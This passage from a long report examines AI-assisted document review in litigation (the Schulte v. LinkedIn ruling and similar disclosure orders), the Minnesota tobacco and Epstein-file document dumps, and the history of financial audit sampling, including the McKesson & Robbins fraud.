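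A later edition of the survey drew 47 responses between August and November. *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026) reports that 23 respondents priced both AI review and on-site attorney review by the document. Of these, 18 put AI review in a clearly lower price band, and none put it in a higher one. These prices are self-reported, come from a small sample, and may not include the cost of human checks or of handling documents that the software can't process. Robinson also works for a company that sells such reviews.

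The remaining human work may be getting more expensive. In *A complete analysis of the Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey*, Robinson (2026) found that more respondents chose the higher price bands for project management and expert testimony, while answers for processing and storing data shifted toward lower prices.

Some vendors now include AI review in a subscription. Benjamin Chi of the law firm Finnegan said that Relativity's decision in October 2025 to include unlimited AI review had started a price war, and that its rival Everlaw had announced a similar plan within weeks. "Unlimited" may overstate the offer. Arnold & Porter still described a charge per document in April 2026, and according to Cormack and Grossman, Relativity's documentation sets an allowance and extra charges for going over it.

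Language models have become a common option in document review, but there is little sign that they have displaced predictive coding. The Journal of Technology Law & Policy article cites a 2025 survey in which 52 percent of in-house lawyers said they used generative AI. That figure covers all legal work, so it does not show how many lawyers used AI to decide which documents to hand over.

Many lawyers still prefer continuous active learning for that decision, which has the longer record in court. McQuillen and McCann's *AI and the evolution of document review and production* (2026) calls continuous active learning the gold standard where a court or regulator must approve the method, and recommends combining it with generative AI. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) notes that no authority had yet declared it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents are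 responsive.

Their caution is more about precedent than performance. Judging by Redgrave's data, a firm with a well-trained classifier would gain little accuracy by switching to a large language model, but a firm with no labeled documents and one lawyer who knows the case well could save a lot of time.

Cameron worries more broadly that lawyers also use these products to write summaries and chronologies, which the Redgrave study did not test. A sample of documents with yes-or-no labels can show how many responsive ones a search missed, but not whether a chronology omitted an important meeting or misstated an email it cited.

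## Schulte v. LinkedIn: how much of an AI review the other side may inspect

Redgrave gave its critics the data from its test, but opposing parties in a lawsuit seldom get such data. On 30 June 2026 Laurel Beeler, a federal magistrate judge in northern California, refused to order LinkedIn to disclose how well a language model was selecting documents for *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. The plaintiffs, subscribers to LinkedIn's Premium service, accuse the company of monopolising professional social networking and overcharging them.

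LinkedIn first ran 25 search strings, or combinations of keywords, on the files of 19 people, called custodians. That left 204,444 documents for aiR for Review, the Relativity product that Redgrave had tested. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* reports that LinkedIn disclosed the strings and the tool on 15 May. The plaintiffs asked for more information eight days later. LinkedIn told them that it had used no training set, that aiR was making the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people were checking samples from each category of decision.

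Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role. But the plaintiffs never objected to the model making the final decisions, so Beeler did not have to rule on whether it was accurate enough. Her order also does not bind other courts. In England, the Competition Appeal Tribunal declined in December 2025 to require or forbid AI-assisted review in a case against Meta, but that ruling concerned AI that helps human reviewers.

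### The three requests

The plaintiffs asked Beeler to stop LinkedIn from using the search strings, because a relevant document that matched none of them would never reach aiR. Beeler refused because the plaintiffs had not shown that any of the 25 strings was too narrow. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her remark that they did not claim to have raised concerns when LinkedIn disclosed the strings. In 2013 and 2020, other courts had allowed keyword culling before predictive coding. She told the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days and said the plaintiffs could come back if the two sides did not agree.

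They also asked Beeler to make LinkedIn run aiR on the complete files of all 19 custodians. Two of the custodians had about 800 gigabytes of data, and the full set would come to several terabytes. Beeler thought the cost of processing, storing and reviewing that much data would be a substantial burden. At the common price of 11 to 50 cents a document, running aiR on the 204,444 documents would cost between $22,000 and $102,000, and the complete files could hold many times as many documents. One discovery company had spent the spring asking whether cheaper AI review should lead courts to require larger searches. Beeler didn't require one in this case, although ComplexDiscovery notes that she was ruling only on these volumes and this evidence.

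Finally, the plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates, the error rate, and the number of people checking aiR's decisions. Beeler refused because the parties' agreement on electronic documents required each side to disclose only whether it intended to use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents. She classed aiR as a form of TAR, so LinkedIn had met that requirement by naming it. According to Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), the parties negotiated the agreement in 2023 and never tried to amend it to cover AI review.

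Her other reason was the rule against "discovery on discovery", which is discovery about how the other side searched its files rather than about the facts of the case. Courts disfavour it because it rarely bears on the claims and rarely justifies its cost. A party can obtain it by showing a "specific deficiency" in the other side's production, but "mere speculation" is not enough. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the size of the review population, and Beeler held that this alone did not prove a deficiency.

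The figures would not have addressed the plaintiffs' complaint about keywords anyway, because a sample of the documents aiR rejected would give no information about documents that never reached it.

### Finding a gap without the figures

The rule is partly circular, because the plaintiffs must find a gap before they can see the figures that might reveal one. They can't measure elusion themselves, since that requires reading the rejected documents, which only LinkedIn has.

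To look for a missing document, ComplexDiscovery suggests that the plaintiffs compare the production with other sources and check for missing custodians and email threads. For example, an executive's reply might quote an email that LinkedIn never handed over, or a rival company might have kept its own copy. These methods work only if the missing document left a trace somewhere else. If a prompt described the case as one about deals with rivals, the model might reject internal emails about the price of Premium. The plaintiffs would then receive complete threads about the deals, which might not mention the rejected emails.

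Witnesses can also reveal that documents are missing, if they remember them. *Ten depositions are too few for this case* (Berman, 2026) describes a 17 July ruling in the same lawsuit, which concerned how many people the plaintiffs could question, not the AI review. No further order on the search strings had appeared by early August.

### Arguments for the refusal

Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) defends the ruling by arguing that a language model is just another predictive engine in an established process and should face the same standard as the older ones. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, add that the producing party should generally choose its own search method, the principle on which Peck decided *Hyles*.

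Producing parties have rarely had to disclose how many mistakes their human reviewers made, and the Verizon and Redgrave studies suggest that those reviewers made many. It would be odd to demand error figures only from parties that switch to AI review, which may well be better. But a court could treat the two methods equally by requiring figures for both. The 2018 Broiler Chicken order did this and gave the requesting party the results.

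Cost is a good reason not to run aiR on several terabytes, but a weaker reason to withhold the figures. LinkedIn already had people reading samples from each category, so reporting the results would have taken little extra work. Even a new sample of 2,400 rejected documents would take 60 to 80 hours at the pace of Redgrave's reviewers. Arguing over the results would probably cost more, since the two sides could dispute every label in the sample.

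Lawyers also have confidential work to protect. American courts generally shield "work product", the material lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, from disclosure, and this includes their written instructions to human reviewers. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) advises lawyers to treat prompts the same way, but notes that courts may still require some disclosure. It raises the same question about aiR's written output, which includes reasons against the model's own decision. A detailed prompt may well reveal a lawyer's theory of the case, while an elusion rate reveals much less and the number of reviewers almost nothing.

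The remaining safeguard is the lawyer's signature under Rule 26(g), which certifies that a reasonable inquiry supports the response. ComplexDiscovery argues that when people read few documents, that inquiry is mostly writing the prompt, sampling the results and keeping records of both. The signature protects better against dishonesty than against honest mistakes. A lawyer could have certified the managed review in the Redgrave test in good faith, because its own quality check had found nothing missing.

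### Cases that allowed more

In several other cases from 2025 and 2026, the other side could inspect more, because the parties agreed to it or a judge ordered it.

| Case | Basis | What the other side receives | Access to rejected documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Schulte v. LinkedIn* | Agreement; judge refused to add to it | Search strings, name of the tool, outline of the checks | None |
| *EEOC v. Tesla* | Agreement | Enough information to negotiate a test of recall | Left to negotiation |
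| *James v. Cerebras Systems* | Agreement | Prompts, model version, validation figures | A sample, if keywords are combined with AI |
| *In re Uber* (2025) | Court order | Samples of social media activity and the lawyers' decisions | Yes, within the samples |
| *FTC v. Uber* (2026) | Court order | 300 documents that reviewers marked non-responsive | Those 300 |
| *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon* | Court order | Prompts used to choose an expert's documents | Already holds the searched files |

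The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces American laws against discrimination at work, reached its agreement with Tesla in February 2025. Tesla had warned that it might use generative AI after narrowing its files with keywords. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Second Stipulated Order Re* (2025) covers any party that uses AI instead of lawyers to decide which files are responsive. That party must try in good faith to agree with the other side on the process and on a "statistically sound methodology" for measuring recall. It must also disclose enough about its tools for the other side to have an informed negotiation.

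TransPerfect Legal's *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) describes the order as one of the earliest public examples of a court recognising AI document review, if not the first. The EEOC could use the order to press for testing of the whole search, including the keywords. But the order sets no recall target and does not mention prompts, so what the agency could verify depends on the negotiations.

The agreement in *James v. Cerebras Systems* goes into far more detail. Robert Illman, a magistrate judge in the same district as Beeler, approved it on 7 July 2026, a week after her ruling. As eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) explains, a party using AI must disclose the model and its version, any culling done beforehand, the types of document it excluded, and all its prompts. It has three business days to send the other side a marked-up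 copy of any prompt it changes. It must also test a sample of the documents the AI rejected, large enough for a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, which means about 2,400 documents, as in *Da Silva Moore*. Both sides expect elusion to be no more than 3 percent.

Minerva26 reports that the Cerebras parties also agreed on what to do if one of them uses keywords to filter documents before the AI reviews them. They will compare the number of documents found with and without the filter, and the requesting party may sample the documents the filter excluded, which the Schulte plaintiffs had no right to do.

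With the prompts, a requesting party could check whether the definition of relevance was too narrow and try the prompts on its own documents, but it could not run them on most of the documents the AI rejected. The 3 percent limit on elusion also allows more missed documents than it appears to. The managed review in the Redgrave test would have met the limit despite missing more than a third of the responsive documents.

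Disclosing the prompts surprised some lawyers. eDiscovery Today wondered why the parties did not consider them work product. On *Meet and Confer with Kelly Twigger*, a podcast about discovery rulings, Twigger recalled thinking on first reading, "I would never agree to any of this."

### Samples of the other side's decisions

In advice published by Minerva26 after *Schulte*, Twigger recommends negotiating for disclosure at the start of a case, because a court will not order it later. This is sensible, but a judge in the same district ordered some disclosure two days after Beeler signed her ruling.

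In that case the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) suspected that Uber's predictive coding was missing documents. Uber had handed over about 18,000 and said it was a quarter of the way through, so the FTC expected a total of about 72,000, which it called "a shockingly low figure". Uber replied that its one-quarter estimate excluded messages from Slack, a workplace chat service, and that the total would be nearer 156,000. Only about 10 percent of the documents found by Uber's search terms were being marked responsive. Uber thought this was because the terms were broad, while the FTC thought Uber's reviewers were defining relevance too narrowly.

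Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive in the initial seed set. "There is no real way to answer that question without data," he wrote, as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026). A New York court had ordered a sample of the same size in 2017. Uber objected that its choice of training documents was work product. Hixson answered that, by that logic, documents marked responsive would also be work product and nobody would ever have to produce anything. He refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75 to 85 percent because the deadline was only 11 days away.

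Hixson did not require the FTC to identify a missing document first, so the FTC avoided the circularity in *Schulte*. Even a sample of 300 documents can reveal a serious problem. Suppose the seed set is typical of the collection and 15 of the 300, or 5 percent, are responsive. In every 100 documents, Uber's reviewers would have found 10 responsive ones and wrongly rejected another 4.5, missing nearly a third of the responsive documents. The sample tests the labels that trained the software, but not the software's own decisions. LinkedIn used no seed set, so a judge who wanted a similar check there would have to order a sample of the documents that aiR rejected.

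A year earlier, Uber had been the party checking the other side's review. Passengers were suing it over sexual assaults, and in June 2025 the court ordered certain plaintiffs to hand over information from their social media accounts. Favro (2026) explains in *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* that Uber could review samples of the plaintiffs' activity, learn what their lawyers had marked responsive, and negotiate over decisions it disputed. The court acknowledged that this departed from traditional practice but reasoned that whether social media content is responsive can be subjective.

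Humans made these decisions, so in at least one case a court has let an opponent audit human review. Uber could check individual decisions against the posts, which is better evidence than a recall figure the other side calculated. But the plaintiffs, who alleged sexual assault, lost some privacy because they had to let the company see posts that might have nothing to do with the case.

### The prompts behind an expert's report

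Expert witnesses must disclose more than lawyers who search for documents do. The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, is suing Equilon (a Shell company) and others over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. Its expert, the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes, worked with the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, who used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out documents for her to read. Oreskes testified that she used "AI as a sieve".

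In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered CLF to disclose the prompts. According to eDiscovery Today's *Prompts Generated by an Expert Are Discoverable, Court Rules* (2026), he held that the parties' 2024 agreement on expert materials, which did not mention AI, did not protect them. On 20 November the district judge, Vernon Oliver, upheld the order and gave CLF until 18 December to comply. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), Oliver also reasoned that an expert's report must disclose the basis for the expert's opinions, and that the prompts were part of that basis because they determined which documents Oreskes read.

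The ruling does not cover lawyers' prompts in an ordinary document review, because those lawyers are not giving evidence. But it could allow a more thorough check than any of the other arrangements. Donovan–Shell Archive's *Shell Wins AI Disclosure Ruling* (2026), an article drafted with help from ChatGPT, reports that the documents Kaurov searched came from the defendants' own files. With the full set of prompts and the same version of the model, the defendants could repeat the search and look for important documents that Oreskes never saw, though the model's answers might differ. They probably won't be able to repeat all of it, because CLF told them in August 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts.

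## Document dumps: the Minnesota tobacco case and the Epstein files

In a document dump, the producing party hands over so many records, in such poor order, that the requesting party is unlikely to find an important one in time. The producing party can still truthfully say that it disclosed the record. Some dumps are deliberate, but others can result from a rushed review or a very broad request.

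### What Rule 34 requires

Rule 34(b)(2)(E) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the producing party either hand over documents as it keeps them in the usual course of business or organise and label them to match the categories in the request. *Back to Basics*, an account of one ruling on a document dump, notes that the producing party has to show that it complied.

The first option suits a filing cabinet, where a memo's folder label and the papers beside it help to explain it. But a party with disorganized files can argue that it usually keeps them that way. In a case against a defendant named Stockman, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, answered 54 requests by offering several databases from its investigation as it kept them. Stockman called this a document dump. *Recent Decisions Limit “Usual Course” Production Under Rule 34* (2009)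 discusses the dispute among cases that narrowed this option.

Courts have also objected to cruder document dumps. JD Supra describes *Flynn v. Love*, in which the plaintiff offered 30 boxes of documents for inspection in a storage shed without saying where the shed was. In *Money Mailer LLC v. Wade Brewer* (2020), the federal court for the Western District of Washington wrote that a party may not "dump voluminous, poorly organized documents on its adversary". In 2014 a California court ordered Venture either to organise its documents by request or to identify whose files they came from. According to Past Paper Hero's *Venture Corp. Ltd. v. Barrett*, Venture also had to supply searchable text and metadata, such as dates and authors. Orders like this make a party do what the rule already required, so a party that dumps its files may lose little and gain months of delay.

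The requesting party is sometimes partly to blame. In *Raymond James & Associates, Inc. v. 50 North Front St. TN, LLC* (W.D. Tenn. 2020), 50 North handed over everything that matched the agreed search terms without checking whether it was relevant. It argued that the plaintiff, the brokerage Raymond James, had insisted on broad terms. The court said this had no bearing on whether 50 North had to review the results, as an earlier order required. In *Murphy et al v. Minnesota Department of Human Services et al*, a judge declined to call a large production a dump because nothing showed that the defendants had meant to bury relevant documents among irrelevant ones. The judge blamed both sides for never settling what a "substantial number" of documents meant.

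### Thirty-five million pages

In August 1994 the state of Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the big cigarette companies. Smokers had been suing the industry for 40 years without winning damages, and the companies had disclosed few of their internal papers. The companies offered Minnesota the documents they had already produced in other cases, but the state refused.

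*Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999), written by lawyers for the plaintiffs, describes what followed. Brown & Williamson had produced 1,350 pages before 1994 and now produced more than four million. Philip Morris went from about 140,000 pages to more than six million. In total, the companies delivered about 35 million pages to two warehouses, called depositories, in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England.

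The companies resisted the requests before handing over documents. Their lawyers said they did not understand terms such as "smoking and health", "addictive" and "document destruction policies". Brown & Williamson also objected that the plaintiffs' definition of "smoking and health" covered anything "potentially or possibly related to smoking". That objection had some merit, because such a broad definition would bring in many irrelevant documents.

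Much of what the companies handed over was useless. Walburn (1999), in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*, recalls thousands of pages about tobacco beetles. *Filtered or Unfiltered Information* (Weigum and Ravnitzky, 1999), by a tobacco-control campaigner and a law student who used the Minneapolis depository, estimates that nearly a quarter of the depository's contents was junk, such as blank sheets, or already public, such as newspaper clippings. It is unclear from the contents whether the companies padded the production on purpose or sent everything that fitted a broad request.

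### The fight over the indexes

The companies had a much better way to find their own documents. During earlier lawsuits in the 1980s, their lawyers had begun to index the millions of papers on smoking and health. R.J. Reynolds said its index had cost $90 million.

The industry first told the Minnesota court that it had no such indexes, then argued that they were protected as work product. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick examined samples in private and ruled that the companies could withhold their lawyers' opinions and descriptions of subject matter, but had to hand over facts such as each document's number, date, author, recipients and exact title.

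Fitzpatrick calculated how long it would take the plaintiffs to read the documents without the indexes. Five lawyers, each reading a page a minute for twelve hours a day, five days a week, would need nine years to read the nine million pages he expected at the time. At the same pace, the 35 million pages that eventually arrived would have taken about 37 years.

The size of the collection also weakened the companies' claim to secrecy, because a list of several million documents reveals very little about what a lawyer thought important, though a list of fifty might. According to MPR's *Minnesota gets tobacco document guide* (1996), the companies still objected that they would in effect be sharing internal legal documents with their opponents. They lost the dispute, which lasted sixteen months and went to the US Supreme Court.

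A second index came with the documents, because the court had ordered the companies to make one. Weigum and Ravnitzky found it poor. Many entries had no title, and a paper on ingredients that cause cancer might be listed only as "research". Some people's names were spelled more than twenty ways. Each company had its own index, so anyone looking for documents on lung cancer had to run at least fifteen searches.

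### How the lawyers found the memos

Walburn says the team reviewed the documents "one page at a time", using senior lawyers. Among the junk they found a handwritten note by Thomas Osdene, a research official at Philip Morris. Osdene wrote that documents should be shipped to Cologne, where the company had a laboratory, and that he would "act on them and destroy" any important papers sent to his home. A search for "nicotine" or "cancer" would not have found the lines Walburn quotes, because neither word is in them.

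The lawyers copied between one and two percent of the Minneapolis papers. These copies, called the Minnesota Select Set, came to about 380,000 pages, according to CDC's *About the Minnesota Select Set*. The lawyers used fewer than 1,000 documents as trial exhibits. Other states suing the industry obtained the set and mostly relied on it. This saved them years of reading, but it meant that few people looked for what Minnesota's lawyers had passed over.

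The companies had withheld some of the most important papers as privileged, but the lawyers found clues to them in the documents they did receive. A 1978 note contained a complaint that the industry had "abdicated" the management of its scientific research to lawyers, which suggested that scientific papers were in legal files. The indexes then helped the team identify particular documents to challenge.

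The companies claimed that about 250,000 documents were privileged. The court checked samples and ordered the release of 39,000, some because they were science rather than legal advice and others because they related to a possible crime or fraud. One was an R.J. Reynolds scientist's 1955 survey of research linking smoking to lung cancer. Faster reading could not have found it, because the companies had withheld it until then. The companies handed over the documents near the end of the trial, and the case settled in May 1998 for more than $6 billion.

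### What the archive yielded later

The settlement opened the depositories to the public. Within months, reporters found that tobacco lobbyists gave money to legislators' favourite charities and that federal judges had accepted trips to events the industry sponsored. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired to mislead the public about smoking. MPR News' *Tobacco companies must keep turning over documents to Minnesota* (2006) reports that she also ordered the companies to keep adding to the Minnesota collection.

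Many of the papers are now online in an archive at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), which also holds records from the opioid, chemical and food industries. The UCSF Industry Documents Library (2023) counted 1,145 publications that cited its documents.

Researchers usually began by searching for a name, then used each document to find the next. For *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, which examined a study of secondhand smoke, they searched for the scientist Roger Jenkins and then for papers with nearby Bates numbers, the serial numbers that lawyers stamp on each page. They reviewed about 500 documents. Searching nearby numbers helps only if related papers have been kept together, which is a practical reason for Rule 34 to address the order of documents.

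*Tobacco industry issues management organizations* reconstructed a global network of industry groups from about 1,000 documents. Its researchers started collecting them in 1999 and were still searching in 2007. A lawyer with a trial date could not have searched for that long. Document dumps work mainly because the reader has a deadline, so they work less well against historians than against litigants.

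### The Epstein releases

Jeffrey Epstein, a financier, died in prison in 2019 while facing federal sex-trafficking charges. The Epstein Files Transparency Act, signed on 19 November 2025, gave the US Justice Department 30 days to publish its records about him. Rule 34 did not apply because nobody had requested the files in a lawsuit.

The first release came on the deadline, 19 December. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, told NPR that it seemed "at very best incomplete" (Michigan Public, 2025). On 30 January 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) published more than three million further pages, 2,000 videos and 180,000 images, bringing the total to nearly 3.5 million pages. OPB's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026) notes that the files were not in chronological order. The department provided a search page, but the legal news site Above the Law called the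 database "janky".

Feiner (2025), in *DOJ appears to bungle Epstein Files redactions*, reported that some of the department's redactions in the December release failed to hide the text beneath them. In other places the department had not redacted victims' names. Annie Farmer, who has spoken publicly about Epstein's abuse, told NPR of lists with 50 names and only one redacted (WUFT, 2026). One document contained unredacted photographs of 21 survivors. Lawyers for several survivors wrote that the department "needed only to type each victim's name into its own search function" (AlterNet, *Epstein survivors feel 'deep sense of betrayal' by Trump’s DOJ*). The department later had more than 47,000 files offline for further review, according to a CBS report republished by Reader Supported News.

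In other files, the department redacted too much. In December it blacked out all 119 pages of one grand jury document, then re-released them two days later with what it called "minimal redactions" (Phillips, 2025, *DOJ says it re-released 119 pages of Epstein files that were redacted*). Republican and Democratic lawmakers who saw unredacted files said the department had wrongly blacked out parts of them (ABC News, 2026, *Lawmakers who reviewed unredacted Epstein files blast DOJ over blacked-out names*).

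Members of Congress could in principle check every redaction, but they had only four computer terminals (Glantz, *UCSF Makes Internal Firearm Industry Documents Public*). Four people working full time, each reading 100 pages an hour, would need more than four years to read 3.5 million pages.

### The department's explanation and its critics

The department says it collected more than it needed, and that the pages it held back were duplicates, privileged, unrelated to the cases or covered by the act's exceptions. It says it told more than 500 reviewers to redact only to protect victims and their families, and that it did not redact notable individuals. CBS News' *What's missing from the Epstein files?* quotes the department's claim that it released "every document required" by the act.

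Critics mainly accuse the department of concealment. Some survivors and lawmakers say the redactions protect powerful men. Suspicion grew in February, when news organisations reported that records mentioning President Trump were missing. *Inconvenient fact about the Epstein files* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the records concerned uncorroborated accusations and that the department said it would check whether it had withheld them improperly. According to the newsletter Think Politics, the department said reviewers might have "improperly tagged" some documents.

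A mistaken tag could easily remove a document from the release. Under the department's instructions, which Rye (2026) quotes in *The Justice Department Wrote Down How to Make the Epstein Files Disappear*, reviewers had to give each document one of five tags. If they chose "non-responsive", they had to move on to the next document. They could also mark an email as a duplicate if a longer chain included it. Rye sees these tags as a way to avoid the act's limits on redaction, although lawyers use similar tags in ordinary reviews.

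The Justice Department treated handwritten FBI interview notes as duplicates of the typed reports based on them. Emmet Sullivan, the judge in a lawsuit by the journalist Katie Phang, rejected that argument and ordered the department to release the notes. The department appealed on 17 November (Jana, 2026, *Justice Department Appeals Order to Release Epstein FBI Interview Notes*). In the same lawsuit, a judge ordered the department to start reviewing foreign-language records, which Phang said it had skipped. The department argues that Phang has no right to sue (The Dispute Index, 2026, *Phang v. Blanche*).

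Haste could explain many of the errors. The department says it reviewed about six million pages. If 500 people each read 100 pages an hour, reading everything once would take them 15 working days, not counting time for redaction or checking. A former federal prosecutor said in Fox News' *Former federal prosecutor describes redaction process for DOJ investigations* that the task went far beyond normal disclosure.

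Glantz (2026), who helped found the UCSF archive, disagrees in *DOJ should have been able to easily release properly redacted Epstein files*. The archive's redaction specialist estimated that software could remove known victims' details from 3.5 million pages in a couple of days, plus time for checks. That assumes a complete list of names and good scans. If the estimate is right, the unredacted names point to poor work, since leaving them in protected nobody. The estimate does not explain why records were withheld, and the public evidence does not establish a motive.

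The act's breadth also made the release larger. Congress asked for nearly everything related to Epstein, and the department included any responsive material the public had sent to the FBI, warning that some of it might be fake. A narrower law would have produced a more useful collection but left the department more room to decide what mattered.

### Searching the files with AI

The New York Times answered its first question with an AI search tool two days after the January release. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool works. A reporter asks a question in ordinary English, and a language model turns it into database queries. The tool searches the files, the newspaper's archive and headlines from other outlets, then writes a report that cites its sources and flags what seems new.

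By mid-June more than 100 journalists had asked the tool 4,500 questions, and its reports had contributed to at least 20 published stories. The newspaper told reporters to distrust any statistics the tool gave and to check every finding against the original document. The public has similar tools. Epstein Wiki's *Democracy Defenders Fund v DOJ and Expedited FOIA Processing for Epstein Records* (2026) links to a chatbot called Ask Epstein AI, a document search and a reverse image search.

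Twenty stories show that the Times tool found useful documents, but Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how many it missed. Their published sample query searches for pages that contain a person's name or a variant of it. The language model may produce more variants than a paralegal would, but this is still a keyword search, and it can miss a page that refers to someone only by a nickname.

The department had released many pages more than once, so the tool also had to detect duplicates. It compared the text and appearance of each page with those of its closest match. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a sample and estimated that it caught 86 percent of true duplicates, but that only 28 percent of the pages it flagged were duplicates. If those rates hold for the whole release, the tool wrongly flagged roughly 450,000 of its pages, or one in six.

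The sample query excludes flagged pages. Some of those pages were differently redacted copies of the same page, which Nguyen and colleagues rank among the most useful finds because one copy may show a name that the other hides. A filter meant to make the number of pages manageable could therefore have hidden some of the best evidence, though reporters could also search for such pairs directly.

### Cheap reading and cheap volume

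One person reading 100 pages an hour would need 15 working years to read three million pages. Software removes most of that work. Running a language model over the 3.8 million documents in the Minneapolis depository would cost about $420,000 to $1.9 million at the common price of 11 to 50 cents a document. R.J. Reynolds spent far more than that on its index alone. *GovScape* (2025) offers a public search of 70 million pages of government PDFs. Relying only on an opponent running out of time or money is a weaker tactic now than it was for the tobacco companies.

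Software still needs legible pages. In 1999 Weigum and Ravnitzky expected text-recognition software to read about 80 percent of the Minneapolis documents. Today's software would probably read more, but it can't recover words lost in a bad scan, the folder a memo came from, or pages that were never released.

An outside list can at least show that pages are missing. CBS compared the Epstein release with an index from the criminal case against Ghislaine Maxwell, Epstein's accomplice. More than 70 percent of the documents in the index could not be found under their original numbers, according to a summary by the podcaster Capucci. That is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't measure how much the department withheld, because some of the documents may be in the release under new numbers. The department could answer many of those questions by publishing a table that matches the old numbers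 to the new.

Software can also add to the number of documents that need review. Companies now keep AI-written drafts, meeting notes and summaries, all of which may be responsive, and anyone can use AI to send an investigator thousands of plausible tips. Suppose a collection has a million one-page documents, ten of them critical, and software flags all ten along with 1 percent of the rest. People then have about 10,000 pages to read, which takes 100 hours at 100 pages an hour. If nine million pages of similar AI-written text are added, the software still finds all ten and may still be affordable to run, but people have about 100,000 pages to read, which takes 1,000 hours.

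They could make the software stricter, which might lose some of the ten, or have it group similar pages and show one from each group. Grouping works well on repetitive filler, but the duplicates in the Times tool show that two similar pages may differ in a single important line.

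## Financial auditing: from checking every entry to sampling to testing whole ledgers

An auditor gives an independent opinion on whether a company's financial statements are fair. The auditor needs enough evidence to judge whether the totals are seriously wrong, but doesn't have to find every relevant record, which a lawyer in discovery is supposed to do. Auditors first tried to get this evidence by checking every entry, then by checking a sample. Many now run software over the whole ledger.

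### From vouchers to test checks

A bookkeeper's entry is normally supported by a voucher, such as an invoice or a receipt. Victorian auditors compared entries with their vouchers, checked that clerks had copied figures correctly from one book to another, and added up the columns again. Matthews (2006) found from interviews, questionnaires and old textbooks that this kind of audit was typical in Britain until the 1960s. The auditor often did a fair amount of the client's bookkeeping too.

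An 1881 British textbook told auditors to examine all of a company's transactions, and its 1910 edition repeated the advice. Even in the nineteenth century, though, some auditors tested only part of the books, and probably more did so than historians used to think.

In a test check, the auditor examines some of the entries and accepts the rest if those are sound. The auditor might pick every entry in one month, or every entry above a certain amount. American auditors moved from detailed audits to test checks in the early twentieth century, when checking everything had become an enormous job. Matthews attributes Britain's later move to sampling to the growing size and professionalism of the companies being audited. A large company usually has controls of its own, such as a rule that one employee orders goods and another approves the payment. An auditor who finds that the controls work can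 check fewer entries.

Test checks are easy to evade if the pattern becomes known. A bookkeeper who learns that the auditor always reads December can hide a theft in June. And because the auditor picked December by judgment, they can't use a clean result to calculate a limit on the errors in the other eleven months.

### McKesson & Robbins

The fraud that did most to change American auditing took place at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, and had little to do with how many entries the auditors checked. The company's 1937 balance sheet showed about $26 million owed by customers and $44 million of inventory. According to a summary of the evidence by the American Institute of Accountants (1939), roughly $9 million of the customer debts and $10 million of the inventory did not exist. The company's president and three of his brothers, all using assumed names, had allegedly invented a trade in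 crude drugs with foreign customers.

The auditors spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 accounts. They compared customers' balances with invoices, shipping papers and stock records, and the prices of the drugs with those in trade journals. The prices agreed, but the papers were forgeries. Five Canadian suppliers, which supposedly stored the drugs, had also mailed confirmations of the quantities directly to the auditors, but these suppliers were dummy firms run by someone working with the president.

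The auditors did not write to the customers. The president had asked them not to, and they thought it unnecessary because the accounts showed large payments arriving after the end of the year. A third company, also a dummy, had guaranteed the debts.

A better way of choosing entries would not have helped much. More than a third of the money customers supposedly owed was fictitious, so almost any sizeable sample would have included false items. The auditors had looked at false items and accepted them because the supporting papers matched.

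Before 1939, American auditors generally did not watch a company count its stock. After the scandal, the profession made it normal to attend the count and to write to customers about what they owed. The Canadian confirmations show that a written reply is not enough unless the auditor has established that the firm sending it is real. Lawyers for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked at the hearings whether auditors should independently check that a client's trading partners exist.

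### Reasonable assurance and material errors

Auditors offer reasonable assurance that financial statements contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. Reasonable assurance means high confidence, but not certainty. American accounting rules, quoted in the National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, define a misstatement as material if it would probably have changed or influenced the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the accounts. A bank deciding whether to lend to a company with $5 million in annual profits would care about a $1 million error, but probably not about a $2,000 one.

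For each account, the auditor also sets a tolerable misstatement, the largest error the auditor will accept there. It is usually lower than the figure for the statements as a whole, because errors in several accounts can add up.

Accountants had known about random sampling since at least 1933, but they first used it mainly to test whether clerks had followed procedures. Testing amounts of money was harder, because most entries are correct. The standard formula for a margin of error depends on how much the errors in the sample vary. If an auditor draws 100 invoices and finds no errors, there is no variation, so the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the auditor had proved that the whole account was correct.

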